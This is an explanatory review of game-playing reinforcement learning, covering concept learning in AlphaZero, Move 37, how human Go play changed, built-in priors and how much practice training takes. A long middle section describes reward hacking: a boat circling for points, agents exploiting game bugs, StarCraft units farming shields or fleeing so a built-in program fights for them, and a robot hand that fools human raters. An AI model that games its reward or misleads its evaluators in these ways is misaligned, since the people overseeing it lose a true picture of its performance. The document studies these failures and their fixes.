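Many concepts became much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 training steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. The researchers also tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position. Material, the value of the pieces on each side, began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. After 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's piece values were close to those in chess books.

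Standard openings appeared between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. At the start, Black's four most common replies to 1. e4 (White moves the king's pawn two squares forward) had a combined probability of 20%, because they were four of 20 possible moves. This soon rose to 80%. It makes sense that openings came after material, because a small advantage from a good opening hardly affects results until both players stop giving pieces away.

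Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive copies, before he had seen the other results. In his view, the copy at 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged exchanges of pieces, while the one at 32,000 evaluated material well. The copy at 64,000 was better at attacking the king, and the copy at 128,000 could predict which attacks would fail. His agreement with the probes makes this order of learning more credible than either method would alone.

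But AlphaZero did not repeat the history of human chess. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied White's first moves were. The table gives each of their figures as the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

| Player | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 20 | About 7 to 8 |
| Human players | About 1.3 (1400–1800) | About 3.7 (end of the 20th century) |

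People began with 1. e4 and gradually added alternatives, while AlphaZero began with every move and narrowed them down. The final figures are not directly comparable because random noise in AlphaZero's training games kept every first move in use. The early human figure comes from only 135 recorded games.

Chance also affected which moves AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black can choose the Berlin defence or the more traditional pawn move to a6. Of four networks trained from different random weights, two gave the Berlin defence about 90% of the probability, and two gave the pawn move nearly as much. The two moves are about equally good in theory, so training to win did little to favour one over the other. The networks that preferred the Berlin defence did so soon after learning the basics, whereas people long considered it slightly worse.

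A probe can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. A probe for king safety might also be detecting something else that usually accompanies a safe king. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers could change the layer's outputs directly and see whether the moves change. McGrath and colleagues warn that this could put the network into a state that never occurs in play and produce meaningless results.

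### What it means to have a strategy

When people say that a network has a strategy, they may mean only that they recognise a pattern in its moves. Often they also mean that the network responds to whatever makes the pattern work. A network that has only learned what to do on certain screens can look as skilful as one that responds in this way, until somebody changes the game.

The best-known example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks from a wall. DQN learned to open a tunnel at the side of the wall, through which the ball could get behind the wall and remove many bricks from above. An observer would naturally say that such a player aims at the tunnel.

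Researchers have often supported such descriptions with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen where a change most affects the network's output, though they look like maps of a player's attention. In one Breakout map, the tunnel stands out. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested whether the network had learned to recognise tunnels, using a version of the game in which they could move the objects. If it had, the map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is.

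The highlighting weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on where things were on the screen, so the map was not good evidence that the network had a general idea of a tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues tested a player trained with A2C rather than the original DQN, and they measured the highlighting but not how often the ball went into a moved tunnel. Their experiment undermines a common argument that these networks aim at tunnels, but it does not prove the claim false.

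In a second game, Amidar, the player walks along a network of passages and avoids enemies. The maps almost always highlighted the score shown on the screen, which has no effect on the game. When the researchers replaced the displayed score with random numbers or kept resetting it to zero, the player earned fewer points, usually because it died earlier. It evidently relied on the display, perhaps to keep its place in a memorised route. Yet the maps looked much the same whether or not the change harmed the player.

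Measurements also showed almost no connection between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the saliency maps highlighted it, even when the researchers moved the enemies. Nearby enemies had seemed to stand out in the maps, as one would expect if the network had learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found 46 claims about players' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Only three had further experimental support.

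Baker and colleagues tested this more directly in hide-and-seek by putting the trained players in new situations. The hiders still did fairly well with more boxes, ramps and teammates than they had in training, and their rewards fell only gradually, so they had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves.

But the players' building skill did not carry over well to other tasks. When the researchers trained them further to build a shelter around a cylinder, the players learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. Hide-and-seek training helped a little on a task that required placing boxes on marked sites. Players from the first phase, before any player had used a box as a tool, did about as well on both building tasks as players from the later phases.

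The hiders had a strategy of building shelters that they used reliably in varied games, but the results give little evidence that they had a general concept of a shelter that they could use for another purpose. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the rest of the hide-and-seek policy for further training to separate them.

### Move 37

The most famous surprising move by a game program is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. At DeepMind's London office, researchers who had helped build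 the program spent an hour or two discussing what its plan might be.

AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human player would choose the move at one in 10,000, an often-quoted figure that Silver gave to Wired after the match. The figure doesn't measure how often people had played the move or how likely it was to succeed. AlphaGo could estimate how likely a human was to choose a move because it had first learned to predict moves from human games.

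Move 37 was remarkable because AlphaGo's search selected it despite its low probability. Many terrible moves probably had probabilities just as low, since a Go board has 325 empty points after 36 moves without captures, and sensible players would consider only a few of them.

Move 37 shows that a program trained first on human games can still go beyond them, because self-play and search can favour a move that imitation would almost rule out. AlphaGo Zero's new joseki are better evidence of what a network can find without human examples.

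Silver calls the move brilliant and credits it with winning the game. But one win doesn't show how much a single move contributed, and Silver was judging his own team's program. What professional players did in the following years is better evidence.

### How professional Go changed

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where learning from programs seems to have had the most effect. They used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the best move the program could find. The smaller the gap, the higher the move's quality score.

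The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other very strong programs appeared. The researchers also identified the novel move in each game, the first one that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data. This move should come later and later as the collection of past games grows, but it suddenly came earlier after the programs appeared.

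The researchers then estimated how the quality of novel moves and of all other moves changed, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table is derived from their estimates, with the quality of other moves in the earlier period set to 0.

| Kind of move | Before the programs | After the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | 0.60 |

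Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. On average, novel moves used to leave players in a worse position than other moves did. This gap almost disappeared, but novel moves were still slightly worse, so novelty alone did not make a move better. Each game also has only one novel move by this definition, so the other moves account for most of the overall improvement.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They found that quality had also risen among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although 99% of games had already reached a new sequence by move 21. Memorising exact sequences can't explain these results. But players could have memorised general patterns and applied them in new positions,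 which would be a normal way to learn from a stronger player.

The timing strongly suggests that the programs caused the change, but the study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw them. It also cannot separate the influence of AlphaGo's published games from the influence of the programs players later used for practice. KataGo learned through self-play, so its evaluations may favour the style that people picked up from similar programs. They are still useful because KataGo is much stronger than the players, but they are not a completely independent measure of quality.

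Poker changed in a similar way after Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 with bets many times the size of the pot, which strong players had generally avoided. Libratus computed its strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that repeatedly adjusts tables of action probabilities, although Dharna and colleagues call the program neural-network-based. A program can therefore find strategies that surprise experts without using a neural network.

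### Teaching AlphaZero's plans to grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find new ideas inside AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters. They needed a different method from McGrath and colleagues, whose probes could find only concepts that people had already defined.

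Schut and colleagues compared positions from a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with positions from a worse line. They looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the two sets of positions, using as few of the numbers as possible. Such a direction may represent the reason for a plan, because it distinguishes a whole sequence of moves, not just one position.

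Most directions found this way would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if another network that lacked it could learn it from examples and then choose better moves. They then compared AlphaZero's internal numbers for its own games with those for human games, and kept concepts that contained something found only in the numbers for its own games. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions that illustrated it clearly.

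In one of these positions, most players would continue attacking on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and prepares to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, only this plan keeps White's advantage. Any strong player knows the separate elements, but the combination goes against the usual human priorities. Schut and colleagues suggest that people decide too early which principles apply to a position, while AlphaZero has no such habits from human teaching.

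Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve positions based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, and their comments showed that they understood and appreciated its plans. The best human players could therefore learn at least some of what AlphaZero had learned without human games.

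The study was small and compared the players only with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from learning to expect unusual moves. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the results do not show that the grandmasters would win more games. The novelty filter is also limited, because a concept absent from a collection of human games may still be one that a grandmaster knows but rarely has a chance to use.

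## High scores won in ways the designers did not intend

Some programs have scored highly by playing in ways their designers did not want, such as driving a boat in circles instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. AlphaZero's plans were different, because although they surprised the grandmasters, they served its designers' aim of winning at chess. Reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, because training makes whatever raises the score more likely, whether or not a person would call it good play.

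### Gaps in the reward and gaps in the game

Reward hacking has two main causes. The first is that the score leaves out part of what the designer wants, so a player can follow all the rules and score well without achieving the aim of the game. The second is that the program permits something nobody foresaw, even though the reward describes the aim correctly.

The corridor game can illustrate both a gap in the reward and a gap in the game. Suppose its designer wants the player to reach the exit and added the coin as a small extra. The reward has a gap because the coin keeps reappearing, so a player can earn more by collecting it repeatedly than by leaving. Now suppose a programming error also gives the player a coin for pushing against the wall in cell 0. The player could then collect 20 coins by moving left 20 times. This is a gap in the game, because the designer's rules give nothing for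 that move.

Dharna and colleagues explain that a gap in the reward usually calls for changing the reward, while a gap in the game usually calls for correcting the program or adding a rule. They add that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the game define the task together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes similar groups among 32 anecdotes about evolutionary programs. In some, the fitness function did not express what the researchers wanted, and in others evolution exploited unknown bugs. Both problems therefore affect evolution as well as reinforcement learning. The collection can't show how common they are, because its editors chose surprising anecdotes.

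Designers often knowingly use a score as a stand-in for their real aim because success is too rare to learn from or too hard to measure. Goodhart's law describes the risk that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### When the coin is worth more than the exit

A corridor player that sees only its cell number and always makes the same choice in a given cell has two options in cell 1. It can go right every time, towards the exit, or left every time, into the coin loop. A player that can also count its moves has a third option. The table gives the return for each strategy.

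| Strategy | No discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 5 | 4.05 | 3.20 |
| Coin loop until time runs out | 10 | 4.62 | 2.75 |
| Eight coins, then the exit | 13 | 5.04 | 2.79 |

The loop earns a coin on every odd-numbered move, so its discounted return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ¹⁸. The exit's reward of 5 comes on the third move, so it is worth 5γ². With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop has the higher return, but with 0.8 the later coins count for so little that the exit does. The two returns are equal at about 0.86. A designer who chose 0.8 would see the player leave and might wrongly conclude that the reward had no gap.

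The third strategy requires going left in cell 1 eight times and then right, which is impossible for a player who always makes the same move there. The eighth coin comes on move 15, and the walk from cell 0 to the exit takes four more moves. A ninth coin would leave only three moves, too few to reach the exit. Without discounting, the player who can count therefore gets the highest return, but spends most of the episode collecting the coin before reaching the exit.

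### A boat race without a finish

Most people would say that the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well a player raced.

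The trained player found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the player scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The cause was a gap in the reward, as with the coin, but the layout of the course also mattered. Dharna and colleagues think that the player would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked the lagoon or if its targets had been slightly different. So a designer cannot judge a reward without also studying the game.

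OpenAI suggested three repairs. The player could imitate people, who nearly always try to finish, or people could rate its episodes. It could also train on many similar games and infer that races are usually about finishing. OpenAI warned that this inference may fail in a new game. For example, a player used to small penalties for leaving the road might treat leaving it as harmless in a game where it is dangerous. A player that imitated people would also no longer learn from scratch. The post includes no test of any of the three repairs on CoastRunners.

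### Bait and a bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours by landing on them, and completes the level when all of them have changed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks on this game with their canonical evolution strategy. Fitness was the game score over at most 25,000 steps. Episodes continued after the player lost a life, so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives.

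One network collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The network lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

Another network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in a seemingly random order. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points before the time limit. The researchers did not know why the game did this.

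The second network did not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes, although its weights were the same each time and only the start varied. Its average of 263,242 came almost entirely from the other eight episodes and is not representative of any of the 30. The other two networks trained with the same algorithm averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

The bait trick follows the rules of the game but exploits a flaw in the reward, because the player earns points when an enemy dies, even without progressing through the levels. The blinking platforms are a bug in the game itself. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report no fix for either. Ending the episode at the first lost life would stop the bait trick, but it would also rule out useful strategies that sacrifice a life, and it would not fix the bug.

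Large rewards distorted play in other games as well. In Space Invaders, a mother ship occasionally crosses the top of the screen, and the best network hit it every time. In Alien, the player picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where new enemies appear, but it did not react when its invincibility ended. The researchers attribute this focus to using the full game scores. Counting every gain as 1, as DQN did, would remove the extra value of such targets, but it would also remove differences in score that matter.

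### Staying upstairs in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player explores a dungeon of around 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and wins by "ascending". The dungeon is different in every game, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a new one. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition between programs that played the game. The organisers ranked the programs by number of ascensions, breaking ties by median score and then by mean score. No program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

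In NetHack, high scores and good play usually go together, but not always. Human games that end in ascension (winning the game) score 6.98 million points on average. Yet a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately try to win with a low score.

Several programs stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. Others ended a game early once they had reached a certain score, to save time. Ranking programs by their median score encouraged such caution. A program might score 400, 600, 800, 1,000 and 20,000 in five games, for a median of 800. If it stayed near the entrance instead, it might score 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100, which raises the median to 1,000 but gives up the one game in which it got far. The organisers also made the programs play all the character types, including weak ones such as the Tourist, so protecting weak characters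 helped raise the median. But characters who don't explore can easily run out of food, and many starved.

Dharna and colleagues say that many high-scoring programs learned this behaviour. Hambro and colleagues suggest otherwise, describing intentional restriction and teams that favoured score over progress. The three best programs overall were hand-written and used no neural network. The winner of the neural category used a trained network for fighting but hand-written rules for exploring the dungeon. It was one of the programs that seemed to stay on the first level, probably because its designers chose that. The case is good evidence that the score was a poor target, but weaker evidence of what networks learn by themselves.

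To fix this, Hambro and colleagues suggest rewarding a series of achievements on the way to ascension. Rewarding only ascension would make the score match the goal exactly, but a program that never ascends would then have no reward to learn from.

### Shields and borders in StarCraft II

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, consists of small battles in StarCraft II. A separate learner controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. To give the learners frequent feedback, the designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health and shields. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists rewards of 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle.

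In StarCraft, units of the Protoss race have shields that recover if nobody attacks them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that the learners exploited this. When they could have killed a Protoss unit, they repeatedly let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again.

A team can earn more points this way than by winning. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a Protoss unit called a stalker has 80 health points and 80 shield points. If a stalker is the last enemy alive, killing it earns 10 points and winning earns 200, while shooting down its recovered shield three times earns 240. A team that could keep track of time would do even better by repeating the cycle for most of the battle and then winning, just as the corridor player does best by collecting eight coins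 and then taking the exit.

This happens because the reward counts damage even when it brings the team no closer to victory. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit, but they do not say how. The patch may not have removed the incentive completely. SMAC scales its rewards so that a battle should give a return of at most 20, but *SMAClite* (2023) points out that the return can exceed this because health and shields recover.

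SMAC also had a loophole. In early experiments, the researchers trained without the intermediate rewards. The return rose, and training seemed to be going well. Jakob Foerster recalls in the same collection that when they watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the learners controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in program took over the team and fought quite well.

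Here the reward was for the right thing, but when the learners crossed the border, the software let a built-in program take control and do the task for them. The researchers changed what happened at the border to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues note that the case would have counted as a gap in the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the learners for leaving, so its classification depends partly on how the problem was fixed.

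### A model of Doom with harmless monsters

A learned model of a game can have gaps too. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model of the shooting game Doom, a playable imitation of the game like the one DreamerV3 learns. They used the evolution strategy CMA-ES to evolve a small controller inside this imitation. Monsters threw fireballs at the controller, and its reward was how long it stayed alive.

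In the first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the imitation game from shooting at all in some episodes. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. The real game doesn't have this weakness, so a policy that relies on it fails there.

Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation. The model had learned from recorded play, so it was unreliable in situations unlike the recordings. The controller also received the model's internal numbers, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory, and could therefore steer the model into errors more easily. Optimisation then favours the errors that help the player. If one strategy survives for 600 steps in the real game and 620 in the model, while another survives for 200 in the real game and 2,000 in the model, evolution will select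 the second.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, so that a trick depending on one precise error no longer worked every time. Too much randomness would make the model too difficult for the controller to learn in. Another approach is to train the model on recordings of the controller playing the real game. This corrects the errors that the controller has found, but not those that a new controller might find.

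### Pausing Tetris

Programs without neural networks can also exploit their objectives. In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy published a pair of programs that play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. Strange Loop's *Learnfun and Playfun*, a conference talk summary, explains that the first program infers what "winning" means from a person's play, and the second searches for the button presses that win the most.

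For these programs, winning means increasing certain numbers in the console's memory, whatever those numbers stand for. This worked well in games such as Super Mario Bros., where a player makes progress by moving to the right. Murphy's program played very badly in Tetris, where the player has to fit falling blocks together. According to the blog post *Level 1 of Super Mario Bros. is easy with lexicographic orderings*, the program paused the game just before losing and never resumed it.

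The program probably paused because continuing in any way led to a loss and a lower value, while pausing kept the value unchanged. The pause button worked as it should, so the cause was a gap in the objective, which didn't require the program to keep playing. The post doesn't mention a fix. Removing the pause button would be easy, but the program would then lose because it still couldn't play Tetris.

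### What a repair changes

A repair removes or devalues one strategy, and further training then favours whichever remaining strategy scores best, which may be the one the designer wanted or another loophole. The table shows how four possible repairs to the corridor game would change the undiscounted returns.

| Repair | Straight to the exit | Coin loop | Eight coins, then the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
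| None | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Exit worth 11 instead of 5 | 11 | 10 | 19 |
| Each move costs 1 point | 2 | −10 | −6 |
| Coin appears only once | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Leaving cell 0 costs 1 point | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Raising the value of the exit fixes the problem for the player that sees only its position, but the player that can count still collects eight coins first. A designer who tested only the simpler player would think the problem was solved. The higher exit value outweighs the gain from the loophole but doesn't remove the loophole, so a more capable player can still use it.

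A penalty for every move makes both kinds of player go straight to the exit, but if the penalty is too large, a player can get a higher return by ending the episode without reaching the exit. Suppose the corridor also had a trap next to the start that ended the episode at once. With a penalty of 3 points per move, a player that entered the trap would have a return of −3, while a player that walked to the exit would earn 5 points and lose 9, for a return of −4.

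If the coin appears only once, looping earns nothing more. A player who can see whether the coin is still there will take it and then leave. Subtracting a point for leaving cell 0 also removes the gain from looping, because it cancels the point from each coin. The extra rewards in Generals.io cancel out in a similar way. Cancelling rewards works only if the real aim already has its own reward. CoastRunners gave no points for finishing, so cancelling the points for targets would have left the player with nothing to aim for.

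Some fixes solved the problem, like the higher novelty threshold that got Whidden's Pokémon network to explore. In other projects, a new exploit followed the fix. After the researchers stopped hiders in hide-and-seek from running away across an endless plain, the players learned to surf on boxes.

Human judgement, one of the fixes proposed for CoastRunners, can also reward the wrong behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

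Dharna and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep distrusting a new reward even after extensive testing. The score alone won't reveal a problem, because it rises whether the player is learning the game or exploiting a gap. In SMAC, the researchers had to watch their units to notice that they were leaving the battle. A separate measure, such as the number of races a boat finishes, can also expose the difference, but if designers use it to train or select players, the players can exploit its gaps too.

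## How much is built in, how much practice it takes and where learned play fails

A player that scores highly in the way its designers intended may still owe much of its skill to them, and may lose that skill when the game changes slightly. Researchers can't tell either from the score, so they have to examine what went into the training and test the finished player under new conditions.

### What designers supply

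The table lists the main things that designers give to networks that learn from scratch.

| Contribution | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules or a simulator | AlphaZero's search used the rules of chess to work out the position after each move |
| Input features | The Generals.io network's input marked the opponent's base once the player had seen it |
| Network design | Ataraxos had separate networks for arranging the pieces and for moving them |
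| Search | AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move of a training game |
| Reward | OpenAI Five earned extra reward for gold and destroyed towers |
| Curriculum | The bases in Generals.io started close together |
| Tuning | DeepMind chose DQN's settings through trials on five Atari games |

Self-play on this scale requires a simulator, although the simulator contains no advice about good play. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 ranked games of Generals.io, and every cell matched the real game on every turn. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to work for practical decisions only where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

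Input features are closer to advice. The Generals.io network received 38 values for each cell of the map, along with the opponent's total army and land over the last 512 turns. A human player would have to remember these totals. The designers included them because they help a player guess what the opponent is doing out of sight.

The network still had to learn how to use this information. Straka and colleagues found one part of the network that responded most strongly to the area where the enemy base probably was. After the two sides had met but before the base was visible, this part picked out the correct block of nine cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This doesn't prove that the network used this part's output to choose its moves.

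Knowledge of a game can also replace practice. The Go program KataGo learns through self-play, but its input marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long chase across the board. During training, it predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's improvements made learning several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo. Some of these improvements were not specific to Go, so Go knowledge accounts for only part of the gain.

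### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

DeepMind called its paper on AlphaGo Zero *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* and described the program as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this description. He treats the abilities of any person, animal or program as a function of four things:

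cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in much more than that, including the tree search, the rules and the board's layout. They used convolutional layers, which can recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value, so each position could stand for eight. DeepMind did not use this symmetry for chess, which lacks it because pawns move in only one direction. Marcus points out that this choice required people who understood the games.

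Marcus considers DQN closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero because it had no tree search, rules or game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick actions. He infers that AlphaGo Zero owed some of its strength to its additional structure. He also suspects that DeepMind tried DQN on Go without success, but he has no evidence for this. The two programs differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much any one part contributed.

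Later programs managed without some of the parts on Marcus's list:

- **Symmetry:** AlphaZero did not use it even in Go, and still beat AlphaGo Zero, although it trained on far more games.
- **Rules:** MuZero learned its own model of the game for its search. It played both Atari and board games, which Marcus had expected to require more built-in machinery than DQN or AlphaGo Zero had.
- **Convolution:** Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into patches and learns how they relate.
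- **Tree search:** The Generals.io network used none, either in training or in matches.

However, every program had at least one of these parts, and its designers built in other structure as well. The results therefore support Marcus's general claim that learning needs a starting structure, but they do not support the idea that any one of these parts is needed in every game.

The main reply to Marcus is that general methods need much less knowledge of a particular game than earlier programs did. Deep Blue's designers wrote down what makes a chess position good, but AlphaZero had to learn it. Plaat describes the history of game programs as a shift from game-specific rules to methods that learn what matters and create their own examples.

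In Generals.io, the strongest program that doesn't learn, Human.exe, works through about thirty hand-written plans each turn and plays the first that applies. It also uses special procedures to gather armies, expand, intercept attacks and estimate where hidden armies went. The network of Straka and colleagues had no such plans and learned only from wins and losses, yet it won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe.

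Each side is right about a different kind of knowledge. "Tabula rasa" is an exaggeration, because AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it a lot of structure for learning and looking ahead. But they told it almost nothing about which legal moves are good, the kind of knowledge earlier programs depended on. Marcus acknowledges that nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem.

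### How much practice it takes

Learning from scratch usually takes far more practice than a person gets. The last column of the table shows how long the practice would take at normal speed without a break, assuming that a game of Go or Stratego lasts an hour.

| Player | Game | Amount of practice | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester in the DQN study | Each Atari game | – | About 2 hours |
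| EfficientZero | Each Atari game | 400,000 frames | Just under 2 hours |
| DQN | Each Atari game | 200 million frames | 38 days |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 4.9 million games | 560 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million games | 3,300 years |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 163 million games | 18,600 years |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | – | About 45,000 years |

OpenAI gave the figure for OpenAI Five in 2019. DQN practised each game more than 400 times as long as the tester did. A person who played Go for eight hours a day for 20 years would finish about 58,000 one-hour games, and even the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero played 84 times as many. But it also became stronger than any person, so some of the extra practice went into reaching a higher level of play.

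Fast simulators make this practice possible. The Generals.io simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor when moves are random. A turn of the real game takes half a second, so one second of simulation at that speed covers about 248 days of play. Training is slower because the network also has to choose the moves and learn from them.

EfficientZero is the exception in the table, because its average score passed the human baseline after no more practice than the tester had. A network that starts with random weights therefore does not have to learn slowly, at least in these games. The tester had also spent years learning about objects, falling, enemies and other games before the two hours of practice.

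### Taking away what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this earlier knowledge helps. They had 40 people play a small game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids hazards to reach a princess. Without instructions, the players finished in about a minute, after about 3,000 keyboard inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with unfamiliar textures instead of recognisable pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

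A reinforcement learning program with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million actions for either version of the game. It had never learned what a ladder or a princess looks like, so the pictures had no special meaning for it.

For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. They changed its appearance but not its layout or rules, and recruited 120 people for each version. The table gives the averages.

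| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Background that resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
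| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players could no longer tell what the objects were for, but they could still see that the blocks might be worth visiting. Hiding the real blocks among decoys removed that clue too, and the time to finish the game rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes.

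With all the clues removed, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute figure may be too low, because slower players were probably more likely to quit.

To check whether the changed pictures were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to the small game and trained the curiosity-driven program on each version. Plain blocks, decoys and a confusing background made no significant difference. But the program needed nearly twice as many actions when platforms and ladders of the same kind no longer looked alike.

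The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional layers, which process similar patterns similarly wherever they appear. This fits Marcus's argument, since the program did worse when the game broke a regularity that its designers had built into the program. The evidence is limited because the averages cover only five successful runs per version and the program never played the larger game, which was too hard for it.

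Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, the researchers put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Atari games that became too easy

People can often use what they learned in one version of a game when they play another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested whether trained networks can do the same. Earlier researchers had made games harder, but a lower score in a harder game is weak evidence that a network can't use what it learned. Blüml and colleagues instead changed values in the console's memory to make games easier or alter only their appearance.

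The table gives typical scores before and after six of these changes. The networks had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. IMPALA, an actor-critic method, used a more complex network than the other methods.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
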